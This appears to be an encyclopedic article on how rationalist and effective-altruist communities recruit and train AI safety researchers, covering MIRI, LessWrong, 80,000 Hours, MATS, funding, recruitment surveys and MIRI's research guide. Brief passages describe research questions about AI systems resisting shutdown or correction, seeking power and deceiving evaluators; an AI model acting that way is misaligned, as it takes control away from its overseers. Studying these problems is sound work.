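# Rationalist and effective-altruist self-study as a route into AI safety research: recruitment, training and results

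## The communities, the institutions and the stages of the route

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment, one part of the field, is about making systems pursue the goals their designers intended. Some people enter the field through a doctorate in machine learning, and others through ordinary hiring at AI companies. A third route developed from about 2009 in two overlapping communities. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, an online forum devoted to reasoning better. The effective altruism movement tries to find and do what helps others most, and part of it prioritizes risks from AI. Members of both have tried to turn interested outsiders into safety researchers through reading, study groups, workshops, grants and mentored projects.

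### Why the route began outside universities

In the 2000s a student who wanted to do AI safety research had nowhere to enrol. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, but it was a research centre with no degree course of its own. The field was concerned with machines that nobody had built yet, and much of the discussion took place on mailing lists and blogs. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* places the first organisations between 2000 and 2012 and ties their work closely to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits. That association is unlikely to have helped the field's reputation in computer science departments. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first mentioned "Friendly AI", an early name for roughly what people now call alignment, in its third edition of December 2009.

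AI safety became better established in academia in 2016, when Berkeley gained its Center for Human-Compatible AI and a group of machine-learning researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described safety problems in a way that let their colleagues study them experimentally. Teaching lagged behind research. BlueDot Impact, a charity that now runs online courses, says that when its founders were at Cambridge in 2021 there were "no courses, no career paths". This slightly overstates the case, since at least one training programme had been running for three years, but it fairly describes what a university offered.

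### A short history, 2000 to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013. Its first stated mission was to build a friendly, self-improving AI itself. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky told a mailing list in April 2003 that the institute was looking for "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality.

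The book first appeared as blog posts. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006, and Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009 with his own posts as seed material. These posts, called the Sequences, were a long series of daily essays on how to form accurate beliefs, which he finished that April. In its review of the year, the institute, then known as SIAI, called the forum "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its Visiting Fellows had discovered the institute there.

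The fellowship was informal and cheap. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) described 15 LessWrong readers spending the previous summer in a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards and a list of projects. In February 2011 the institute's staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the fellows cost about $15,000 a month in total. Fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. The staff described their outreach as groundwork for building a research team later.

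MIRI turned to research in 2012 and 2013. It held its first week-long mathematics workshop in November 2012 and three more by September 2013. In April 2013 it announced that it would shift effort from public outreach to mathematics. The resulting work on ideal reasoning and decision-making is called agent foundations. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which MIRI spun off in 2012, taught reasoning workshops to the public and later ran recruiting programmes with MIRI. MIRI also wrote guides for people working alone. Its *Get Involved With Our Research* still directs newcomers to its Alignment Research Field Guide and to another guide by the independent researcher John Wentworth.

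LessWrong nearly fell out of use in these years. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, activity fell steadily through 2015 and 2016, until a team led by Oliver Habryka took over in 2017 and relaunched the site with its first full-time developers.

Effective altruism brought careers advice and money. 80,000 Hours, a charity started in Oxford in 2011 and named for the rough number of hours in a career, advises people on which jobs do the most good. It came to rank AI risk among the most pressing problems. The money came mainly from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its support for AI safety to 2015. The smaller Long-Term Future Fund,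 which opened in 2017, pays individuals to study or do independent research.

AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which newcomers do a research project in a team, started in 2018. Training programmes grew much faster after 2021. BlueDot began in 2021 as a set of Cambridge reading groups. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and more than 10,000 people trained by 2026, a total that includes its biosecurity courses. MATS, a full-time fellowship that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, ran its first full-scale programme in the summer of 2022. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS also moved to three fellowships a year in 2026.

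The terms offered to participants have changed as much as the numbers. A MATS fellow in the autumn of 2026 received $5,000 a month, housing, meals and travel, plus $8,000 a month for computing. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists dozens of openings for people outside the usual academic and company hiring channels, most of them funded or free to the participant, and warns that many accept applications only during short windows once or twice a year.

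A few funders provide a great deal of money for this work. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose compiler calls many of its figures best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million, against $60 million for the next largest funder. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a spring 2026 recruiting post, a Coefficient Giving staff member expected AI grants of around $1 billion that year. These grants also pay for things other than training.

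The field these programmes train people for is still small. BlueDot Impact's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said in October 2026 that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full time on making AI go well. BlueDot alone has taught several times that many people, so most of its students cannot have gone on to full-time jobs in the field.

### The five stages

Few people follow exactly the same path, but most paths have the same parts in much the same order.

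| Stage | What the newcomer does | Examples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Meets the case for worrying about advanced AI and considers working on it | LessWrong essays, student groups, 80,000 Hours |
| Study | Learns the arguments and the technical skills, alone or with others | BlueDot's courses; ARENA, a programming bootcamp of about a month |
| First project | Produces a small piece of research, usually part-time and unpaid | AI Safety Camp; SPAR, which matches applicants with mentors online |
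| Mentored research | Works full-time on a stipend under an established researcher | MATS; the Anthropic Fellows Program |
| Paid post | Holds a salaried research job or lasting funding | Nonprofits, universities, government institutes, AI companies |

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide posted to LessWrong in May 2026, describes nearly the same stages. It starts at the taught course, presumably because LessWrong readers have already made first contact. The guide estimates that the whole move takes several months if things go well and a year or more in the median case, and expects most people to do several part-time projects in a row before one yields a strong result. It advises some people to skip stages, such as machine-learning researchers with several publications, who should apply directly to the most selective fellowships or to jobs.

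Later stages also accept a much smaller share of applicants. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. The *Roadmap* estimates that someone who applied to three to five SPAR projects in autumn 2025 had about a 20% chance of getting in. For MATS in summer 2026, the figure is about 5%. Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models), accepted 32 people from more than 2,000 applications to its autumn 2025 fellowship, or at most 1.6%.

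### Counting the researchers gained

Those percentages are acceptance rates (the share of applications that succeed), not conversion rates (the share of people at one stage who reach a later one). The conversion rate from first project to mentored research can be much higher than any one programme's acceptance rate, because someone MATS rejects may get into another fellowship the same month, or into MATS a year later. It can also be lower, because some people never apply.

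Even a perfect set of conversion rates would show only how many people travelled the route. To judge what the route achieved one needs its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A simple model puts the two together:

researchers gained = entrants × c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ × s

Entrants are people who make first contact. The four *c* terms are the conversion rates from each stage to the next, and *s* is the share of people reaching a paid post who would not have done so otherwise.

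In an invented example, 10,000 people make first contact, 2,000 go on to study, 500 complete a first project, 100 win a mentored place and 80 find a paid post. The organisers can truthfully report 80 researchers. If three quarters of the 80 were able and determined enough to have found safety jobs by themselves, *s* is 0.25 and the gain is 20 researchers. If nine in ten would have found them, *s* is 0.1 and the gain is 8. If the whole effort cost $8 million, the cost per researcher is $100,000 on the organisers' count, $400,000 when *s* is 0.25 and $1 million when *s* is 0.1.

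Because the factors multiply, halving *s* reduces the product as much as halving the number of entrants. A programme can count its entrants from a register, but it can only estimate *s*, because *s* depends on what people would have done otherwise.

The model has other simplifications, some of which make it underestimate the benefit of recruitment and others overestimate it. It counts only the number of researchers, so it leaves out the benefit of bringing someone into the field two years sooner or making a researcher better. It also leaves out what the recruits would otherwise have done, which might also have been useful. It treats the conversion rates as fixed, but if mentors can take only 100 people, doubling the entrants halves the rate at that stage. And where employers have a set number of jobs to fill, one more trained candidate gives them a better choice of whom to hire but doesn't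 add a researcher.

### Two biases in the evidence

Nearly all the figures on how newcomers fare come from the programmes or people close to them, and two distortions recur in these figures.

Response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fellowship has 400 former members and half of them work in AI safety. If 100 of the 200 in the field reply but only 20 of the other 200 do, the survey will show 83% working in AI safety instead of 50%, even if every respondent answers honestly. MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey, which drew 123 replies, was voluntary and that the sample leans heavily towards engaged or successful alumni. Response bias mainly inflates the conversion rates in the model.

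Selection bias distorts *s* because programmes choose people who were already likely to succeed, so their alumni would look good even if the programme had taught them nothing. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and about 120 received offers after a screening that scored their research and engineering skills. The *Roadmap* suggests, on anecdotal evidence, that the median person who gets into a full-time fellowship has already been first author of a paper at a leading machine-learning conference or done something equivalent.

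More survey replies would not solve this problem. MATS asks alumni how much the programme mattered to them, but cautions that their answers are subjective and "not a controlled estimate". A better check compares applicants who just got in with those who just missed, or admits applicants near the cutoff by lottery, so that the two groups start out alike. Even then, with so many fellowships now open, some of those who missed will join another one, and the comparison will measure one programme against its rivals instead of against no programme.

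## How people are recruited: writing, university groups, careers advice and personal contact

People usually come across the case for AI safety work several times before they act on it. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, read a Harry Potter fan fiction at 14, went to a rationality summer camp in his late teens and spent time with the effective altruism group at Cambridge. He still expected to go into finance when he had a careers call with 80,000 Hours in his second year. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) includes nine such histories. Asya Bergal, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, says she partly cherry-picked the histories, so they are better evidence of how these channels work than of how often they succeed.

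### Writing and fiction

Much of the writing that has drawn people in, including the Sequences, is not mainly about AI. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky serialised free online from 2010 to 2015, Harry has a scientist as his adoptive father and runs experiments on magic. Some readers, including Nanda, went on to Yudkowsky's other work and found LessWrong.

Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, read the novel and LessWrong in high school. He credits the novel with the idea of "heroic responsibility", roughly that you are responsible for how things turn out, even after you've told someone in charge. But he did not expect human-level AI any time soon until about 2020, when he came across the idea again through effective altruism.

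In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and that almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. Somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy in his first week of university in 2015. He later began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. But when Bergal asked him what had mattered most, he named people, a personal grant and MATS, and didn't mention the book.

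80,000 Hours gave away 45,459 books in 2023 and 32,312 in 2024. In 2025 it also launched a YouTube channel, whose first long video, about the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, passed five million views within months. Bergal calls the results of content work heavy-tailed, meaning that a few works are hugely influential and most never reach many people.

### University groups

In a university group, students meet every week with others who take the subject seriously. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, invited students to an interest meeting with dinner in late August 2026. It then took applications until 6 September for introductory courses in AI safety and AI policy. It also offers members research opportunities, mentors and career contacts.

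Harvard had no formal AI safety group when Gabriel Wu arrived. He joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about threats to humanity's survival. Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, told Bergal that students in the group made sure he applied for things and "didn't get lost along the way". Adam Kaufman came later, when Harvard had an AI safety club. He joined its reading group and made most of his close friends there. He thinks he probably wouldn't have seriously considered a career in the field without being around clever people who were planning one.

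Some groups are now large. Four undergraduate organisers (andrewxcai, Sefika and colleagues, 2026) say in *We want to run AI safety events for you!* that their past work includes a 50-person weekend retreat, new AI safety groups at two American universities and a 126-member introductory course in effective altruism at Yale.

### Careers advice and job listings

80,000 Hours reaches people who want a useful career and haven't settled on one. In an advice call, the adviser asks about the person's plans and doubts, suggests next steps and makes introductions. Nanda learned from his call that he had been too perfectionist, trying to be sure about a whole career when he could simply have gathered information. He also got introductions to people doing experimental safety work, some of whom he already knew but had never got round to contacting.

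80,000 Hours receives more applications for careers advice than it can meet. Applications rose from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024, while calls rose from 284 to 1,317, or about one for every seven applications. Its job board, which has no such limit, carried 5,498 vacancies in 2024 and drew nearly a million clicks. The charity knows of 142 people who found a post, grant or volunteer project through the board that year, and thinks the true number could be up to three times higher. These figures cover every cause it lists, but in early 2025 it shifted its main effort to helping the arrival of human-level AI go well.

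The charity also sends employers lists of promising candidates. In the first half of 2025, employers hired 15 listed candidates who had not applied and whom they were not otherwise considering. This is unusually direct evidence that the lists changed whom employers hired, although those candidates might have found other safety jobs.

Recruiters can reach many people much more easily than they can reach promising ones. Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships. It reduced both in 2025, after an internal analysis suggested that they were not attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted.

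### Events and conversations

Conferences and retreats seem to matter mainly because newcomers meet people who already do the work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, runs its main conference, EA Global, and backs local versions called EAGx. Bergal speculates that people who have discussed a career change in the abstract online start to treat it as a real possibility when they meet others at the same career stage.

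In 2022 Max Nadeau went to a small retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area, where another guest offered him work as a teaching assistant on a machine-learning bootcamp. He had three weeks to learn the material, and he stayed in the area for six weeks instead of the three days he had expected. The work led to an internship at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and then to a job at Coefficient Giving. Kaufman thinks he probably owes his job at Redwood to a conversation in a hot tub with its chief executive.

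Nadeau might well have found another way into AI safety if he had missed the weekend retreat he calls "extremely random". He had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming, and he already knew safety researchers at Harvard.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Histories like these aren't enough to rank the channels. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tried to rank them with a survey between September and November 2020. It asked advisers to name people who did, or were interested in, "longtermist" work, which aims to benefit the long-run future. This includes work on AI risk, biosecurity and building effective altruism itself, so not all respondents were safety researchers.

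The advisers looked for people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good and had come to look much more promising since mid-2017. As a guide, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 replied. Each respondent received $200, or had it sent to a charity, for a task that probably took about three hours.

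The survey measured "impact" in four ways. Respondents first listed, in their own words, whatever had raised their expected good effect on the world above that of their peers, then picked the four most important factors. Open Philanthropy counted how often each item appeared in these top fours and what share of respondents mentioned it anywhere in this part. Respondents then rated how each of 34 named organisations, written works and meeting places had affected them, and chose the three that had helped most.

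The ratings became "impact points". Slight help scored 1, help 3 and a lot of help 10, and hindrance scored the same numbers with a minus sign. Someone who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for the same item gave it (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point. Advisers also assigned each respondent a confidential weight, their guess at the altruistic value of that person's career. The weighted score was then:

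item's share = sum of (weight × points) for that item ÷ sum of (weight × points) for all items

The answers depended a good deal on how the survey asked the question. Open Philanthropy ranked 13th or 15th when respondents wrote their own answers, and 1st or 2nd when they saw its name on a list. Effective altruism groups fell from 1st or joint 1st to 4th or 7th. Open Philanthropy recommends mostly ignoring its own rank, since it ran the survey, could see who wrote each response, and may have received credit for other items it paid for. It suggests giving the four measures about equal weight.

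Eli Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, estimates in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the recorded influences fell between 2015 and 2018. On average, respondents first heard of these ideas in 2015 and at age 20. They then seemed to take two to four years to become involved enough for the advisers to recommend them.

### Who got the credit

| Category | Share of credit among the 34 items | Share once specific people are included |
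|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Specific people | not counted | about 30% |
| Written works | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | about 10% |

The right-hand column uses one measure, the top-four listings, and shows shares of only the 38% of listings that named a specific person or one of the listed items. The other 62% named things such as a supportive family, an altruistic temperament or "the EA community" in general. Particular people made up about 12% of everything respondents listed, and organisations roughly 15%. The division between people and organisations is also imprecise. When someone credited a careers call with 80,000 Hours, the analysts gave half the credit to the charity and half to the adviser.

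Before the survey, Rose and his colleagues thought that a few efforts might be more than 100 times as important as the rest. The best-scoring items got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total.

University groups received 65–75% of the credit that respondents gave to groups of any kind, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55%. Open Philanthropy points out that these four started earlier than groups at some other leading universities, which began only in 2016 or later. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited. Students at those four universities probably also had more chances to become known to the funder's advisers, which was how people were selected for the survey.

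Open Philanthropy published two tiers instead of a full ranking, partly because it feared that low scores would damage organisations more than the evidence justified. The upper tier contained 80,000 Hours, CEA, effective altruism groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong and CFAR were in the lower tier with OpenAI. They did very well on some measures and much worse on others. Part of CFAR's credit came from programmes it ran with MIRI to find researchers.

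LessWrong would have looked more important if the analysts had scored it together with the Sequences. The survey asked respondents to credit those essays to Yudkowsky rather than to the site that hosted them, so readers drawn in by them counted towards the upper tier.

Open Philanthropy classed ten of the 34 items as rationalist or close to it, and these also drew negative answers more often. On average, a smaller share of respondents' non-neutral feelings about them was positive, though some did very well. Respondents also more often said that these items had set them back, but such reports were rare, and for all but a few items negative points made up less than a tenth of the total. The true level of dislike is probably higher, because the sample would not have included people whom LessWrong or CFAR had put off altogether.

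### The 2023 repeat

The funder ran a similar survey in 2023. Bergal published part of the results in March 2026, listing the influences that 329 respondents named without prompting among their top four.

| Influence | People naming it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
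| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The published figures can't be compared exactly, because the 2020 results are shares of listings and these are shares of people. The top of the list looks much the same, with groups and 80,000 Hours leading the unprompted answers both times. CFAR dropped from the fourth-highest count of top-four listings in 2020, before weighting, to being absent from Bergal's table, which goes down to items that five people named. Its count was already low in 2020, when fewer than 16 people listed it.

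Yudkowsky's writing did much better than CFAR. More than twice as many people named it as named the work of the next writer, William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, whom 17 people named.

Bergal warns that the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting. She thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that more now encounter AI safety directly. If so, neither survey is a good guide to how the channels compare today.

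Her headline figure is that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. Because each person could name four influences, funded items could have made up as little as 15% of all the listings. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the 60% figure in arguing that the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment. 80,000 Hours came second in the survey and gets money from the funder that ran it.

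### Missing failures, and other surveys

Both surveys asked people who had been successfully recruited what had recruited them. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 data include very little about people who started down the path and left it. Without data on those people, one can't calculate a conversion rate. Suppose 20 respondents credit a university group that has had 200 members, and 20 credit a group that has had 4,000. The groups score the same, although 10% of the first group's members went on and only 0.5% of the second's.

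The surveys also do not settle the counterfactual effect. The 2020 questionnaire included a question about whether something else would have had the same effect, but none of the four published measures uses the answers. Respondents also knew that the survey came from a funder of many of the listed items, and some of the advisers who chose the respondents worked for organisations on the list. Bergal says that her team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the 2023 data, but she does not explain how.

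The EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, is open to anyone and reaches about ten times as many people as Open Philanthropy's survey. Its respondents are followers of effective altruism in general, and many are more interested in global poverty than in AI. When asked what had most helped them to have a positive impact, 39% of respondents to *EA Survey 2020* chose personal contacts, 37% the 80,000 Hours website, 32% GiveWell and 26% groups. Apart from GiveWell, these channels also did well with Open Philanthropy's hand-picked sample that year, so it is less likely that the advisers' choice of people explains all of Open Philanthropy's results.

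Personal contacts and 80,000 Hours were also the most commonly reported negative influences in that survey, at 13% and 10%, probably because so many people had dealt with them. More than half of respondents reported no negative influence. Here too, people the movement had driven away were unlikely to fill in the survey.

In the 2024 edition, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in effective altruism, more than any other factor. The figure was still 53% after the analysts excluded respondents whom 80,000 Hours had sent to the survey. The share who had first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong fell from 39% in 2014 to under 10% in 2024. About 45% of the 2024 respondents had first heard of the movement without any outreach on its part, for example from a friend, and some of them would presumably have got involved even if nobody had been recruiting.

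80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, and 61% named it as the biggest influence on their careers. That is weak evidence, because the charity found respondents through its own newsletter, podcast and website, and wrote personally to people it believed it had helped. A more useful result is that 61% had already heard of effective altruism before they came across 80,000 Hours.

### The case for more recruiting

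Bergal uses the survey results to argue that many of the people whom large safety organisations are now hiring could found field-building organisations, or join them early, and would do more good there. She reasons that someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field can almost double what they would have achieved alone. Her own team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and wants more projects to fund. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, agreed that people with the ability to do field-building should strongly consider it, but said he didn't know how many such people there were.

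The argument depends heavily on what the friend would have done otherwise. Suppose a researcher with 40 working years left spends one of them recruiting a friend who also has 40. If the friend would never have joined, the field gets 39 + 39 = 78 years of research instead of 40. If the friend would have joined two years later anyway, the field gains only one year, and if the friend would have joined six months later, it loses half a year. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guesses that knowing people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety sped things up by "like six months or something", though it also led to a summer fellowship.

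In the discussion under the post, one commenter guessed that half of those who start on AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and therefore favoured putting less into the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that very little of the good people in the field do comes from their research, and most comes from helping others understand the situation and what might reduce the risk. The first commenter accepted that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. The second commenter's argument may support recruitment in general, but it considerably weakens the case for recruiting researchers.

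Bergal was asked whether recruits will be ready before advanced AI arrives. She said that many people, including some students, do useful work within a year of getting engaged, though she accepted that short timelines weaken the case for outreach in high schools. The 2020 survey's figure of two to four years suggests a slower process, but it covers a longer period, from first hearing of the ideas to being prominent enough for an adviser to notice.

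A harsher objection was that earlier recruitment of this kind contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so may have been harmful overall. Bergal answered that anyone who blames recruitment for the companies must also credit it with the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risk, and that the world would probably be worse off without that movement.

Another commenter had met dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI whatever their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Someone replied that the field also needs policy researchers, managers and operations staff, but that some people shouldn't move and self-doubt holds back others who should. Kairos, which runs SPAR, has tried to word its decision emails for both groups, nudging some applicants towards other work while discouraging others from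 reading too much into a rejection.

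## Studying alone: research guides, reading lists and grants

Before taught courses spread in the early 2020s, people who wanted to work on AI safety usually studied alone, either in the evenings or while living on savings. Some got grants to study full-time. MIRI published the best-known reading list, which was demanding because MIRI wanted people who could prove new theorems.

### MIRI's research guide

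The guide grew out of a list of university courses. In *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, Helm (2013) explained that he had first thought Friendly AI was a programming problem. He came to see it as mostly a mathematical one because nobody had yet formalised most of the theory it needed.

Nate Soares, a Google engineer who joined MIRI after starting from that list, replaced it the following year with *MIRI Research Guide* (Soares, 2014), which he limited to what MIRI's research used at the time. He dropped the courses on algorithms, functional programming, numerical analysis, quantum computing and machine learning.

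The remaining material began with set theory, computability, logic and probability, often with specific textbook chapters to read. Soares also wanted readers to know the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences between gambles obey a few consistency rules, then there is a function *u* that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when the expected value of *u* is higher for A. All of MIRI's research areas used this model of an ideal agent.

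After the basics, the reader moved on to research topics. The 2014 guide and its later revisions included these:

| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Corrigibility | How could one build a system that lets people shut it down or correct it, when most goals give it a reason to resist? |
| Tiling agents | How can a system that rewrites itself be confident that the new version will still be safe? |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely should a reasoner think a mathematical statement is before it has had time to work out the answer? |
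| Decision theory | What does it mean to ask what would happen if a deterministic program did something it will not in fact do? |
| Realistic world-models | How can a program learn about a universe that it is itself part of? |
| Value learning | By what criterion could a system learn what to value? |

The tiling problem helps explain why the guide contained so much logic. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor will act on its own proofs, so the agent has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. The agent then needs □P → P, where □P means "the system can prove P", for every statement P that might matter. But by Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a system that can prove □P → P can already prove P. A system that could prove □P → P for every P could therefore prove everything, including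 falsehoods.

So the agent can't fully trust a successor that reasons with the same axioms. It can trust one with weaker axioms, but then each generation is weaker than the last. Some attempts to avoid this produced agents that trust their successors too much. Such an agent, if it must press a button at some point, can keep proving that a later version of itself will do it, and so never press the button. When Soares wrote the guide, MIRI had only partial solutions.

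Soares told readers to make sure they knew the basics, then study one topic in depth. They should skip what they already knew and drop any textbook or topic that didn't hold their interest. He thought the shortest path to a job at MIRI was probably to study the material, go to the nearest MIRIx workshop (a local, independently run meeting) a few times, and then attend one or two of MIRI's own workshops and show they could contribute. A later version, *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, still listed a MIRI workshop as one way in. The other was to solve an open problem from the institute's research forum and post the answer.

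### Why the syllabus was mathematics

Soares argued that better computers would not solve the problem, because even with unlimited computing power nobody would know how to specify a system that would reliably do good. MIRI's researchers therefore assumed as much finite computing power as they liked and asked what an ideal reasoner would do with it. They hoped to learn which questions someone would have to answer before building a real reasoner, though they didn't expect to build the ideal one.

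He accepted that engineers often get something working first and understand it later, but he thought this was unwise for machines that might become far more intelligent than people.

The need for new mathematics also affected whom MIRI tried to recruit. *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, written when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, argues that young people are worth recruiting because they are more open to radical ideas, less tied to a career and better at inventing mathematics.

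The argument is weakest in its step from ideal reasoners to real systems. If the AI that companies eventually build works quite differently from an ideal reasoner, a theorem about perfect reasoning may not help anyone make it safe. MIRI gradually moved towards machine learning. It added a research agenda on the subject in 2016, and the guide's basics came to include statistics and an online machine-learning course. In MIRI's 2018 strategy update, Soares invited people who wanted to work on the same confusions through software and experiments.

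By March 2019 MIRI was advising programmers to apply for its AI risk workshops and engineering jobs even if they did not already know its research. For those who still wanted to work on agent foundations, Soares passed on advice from Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI mathematician who had found the introductory class in every branch of mathematics useful and the later classes much less so.

A June 2022 note at the top of the guide says that it has had only light updates since 2015, that MIRI is hiring less, and that newcomers should start with other guides, including John Wentworth's. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* lists alignment papers among the things past donations paid for, and cites the work of MIRI's governance team and a book as more recent results. The 2014 syllabus still teaches a good deal of logic, but MIRI is no longer the obvious employer for someone who completes it.

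### Two people who worked through the list

Soares's own case is unusually well documented. In mid-2013 he had degrees in computer science and economics, had taken two university mathematics courses outside his computer science degree, and was working full-time at Google. *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (Soares, 2014) reports slightly less than 500 hours of study between 11 August and 12 December, with 30 to 40 hours in most weeks on top of his job. He read seven textbooks and finished five, worked through the exercises, and took some of those he couldn't solve to an online mathematics forum. He posted reviews of most of the books on LessWrong and wrote summaries of two MIRI papers.

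He kept up his social life, but his performance at work fell from "exemplary" to "good", and he twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep.

MIRI invited him to the first two days of its December 2013 workshop and said he could stay longer if things went well. He stayed and helped MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein find a new result on tiling agents. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists his write-up among the workshop's results. He became an unpaid research associate in January 2014, a full-time researcher that April and executive director in June 2015. About a year after the workshop, he counted twelve papers that he had helped write, nine of them as main author.

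Alex Turner began his self-study in early 2018, when he was a second-year doctoral student in Oregon working on computational chemistry. He didn't remember much formal mathematics. He had just read the Sequences and become convinced that somebody needed to solve the alignment problem. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls his textbook reviews a journey through MIRI's research guide. They cover set theory, linear algebra, statistics, analysis, computability and topology, as well as AI and reinforcement learning, which the 2014 guide had left out or played down.

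His first success came before most of this reading. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI was advertising a summer internship that required a research proposal. In *Swimming Upstream*, Turner (2018) says that he had not yet read a single result in AI safety. He opened "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", chose the problem that interested him most and had an idea after about twenty minutes. He assumed the idea was flawed, but it worked when he wrote code to test it, and the center accepted him.

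Around the same time, he went to a CFAR workshop, and Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, asked him why he was still working on molecules. He found a new adviser who would let him work on safety, although leaving his paid research post put his funding at risk.

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) lists a dissertation and two papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, selected as spotlights. He then became a postdoctoral researcher at the Berkeley center, mentored MATS fellows, and by 2024 was a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

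Turner thinks he studied badly. He felt he owed a debt until he knew as much as people like Yudkowsky, and a list of prerequisites gave him something definite to do. In 2019 a colleague suggested that he map out the whole alignment problem, but he put it off, telling himself he should read more papers first. He now considers the method he developed for making AI systems avoid side effects "pointless for AGI alignment", and wishes he had moved on sooner from that and from his work on why AI systems might seek power. A commenter disagreed about the power-seeking work, saying that Turner's paper on it was a good way to explain the danger to machine-learning researchers at DeepMind.

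In *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, Turner estimates that a few changes in technique might have doubled what he got from his studies. The first is to use flashcard software that repeats each card at intervals, to help him remember what he reads.

Neither Soares nor Turner studied entirely alone, since Soares had a workshop at the end of his four months and Turner had a university, an internship and a new adviser.

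Like the recruitment surveys, these accounts leave out the people who gave up, so they can't show how often self-study works. Soares wrote his partly to celebrate his appointment. Someone who studied for 500 hours and never heard from MIRI would have had much less reason to publish their timetable.

Getting hired as a mathematician at MIRI may have become harder within a few years. *Is it harder to become a MIRI mathematician in 2019 compared to in 2013?* describes Soares as a possible outlier and reports finding no new mathematicians hired by MIRI since mid-2017. One reader, who had discovered LessWrong in 2018 and had a background much like his, replied that they had concluded MIRI was "full", at least for a while, and had decided to take a degree in mathematics instead.

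### The problem of feedback

Exercises and book reviews are a good way to check whether someone has understood a theorem, but people working alone will find it much harder to tell whether a new theorem would help make AI safe.

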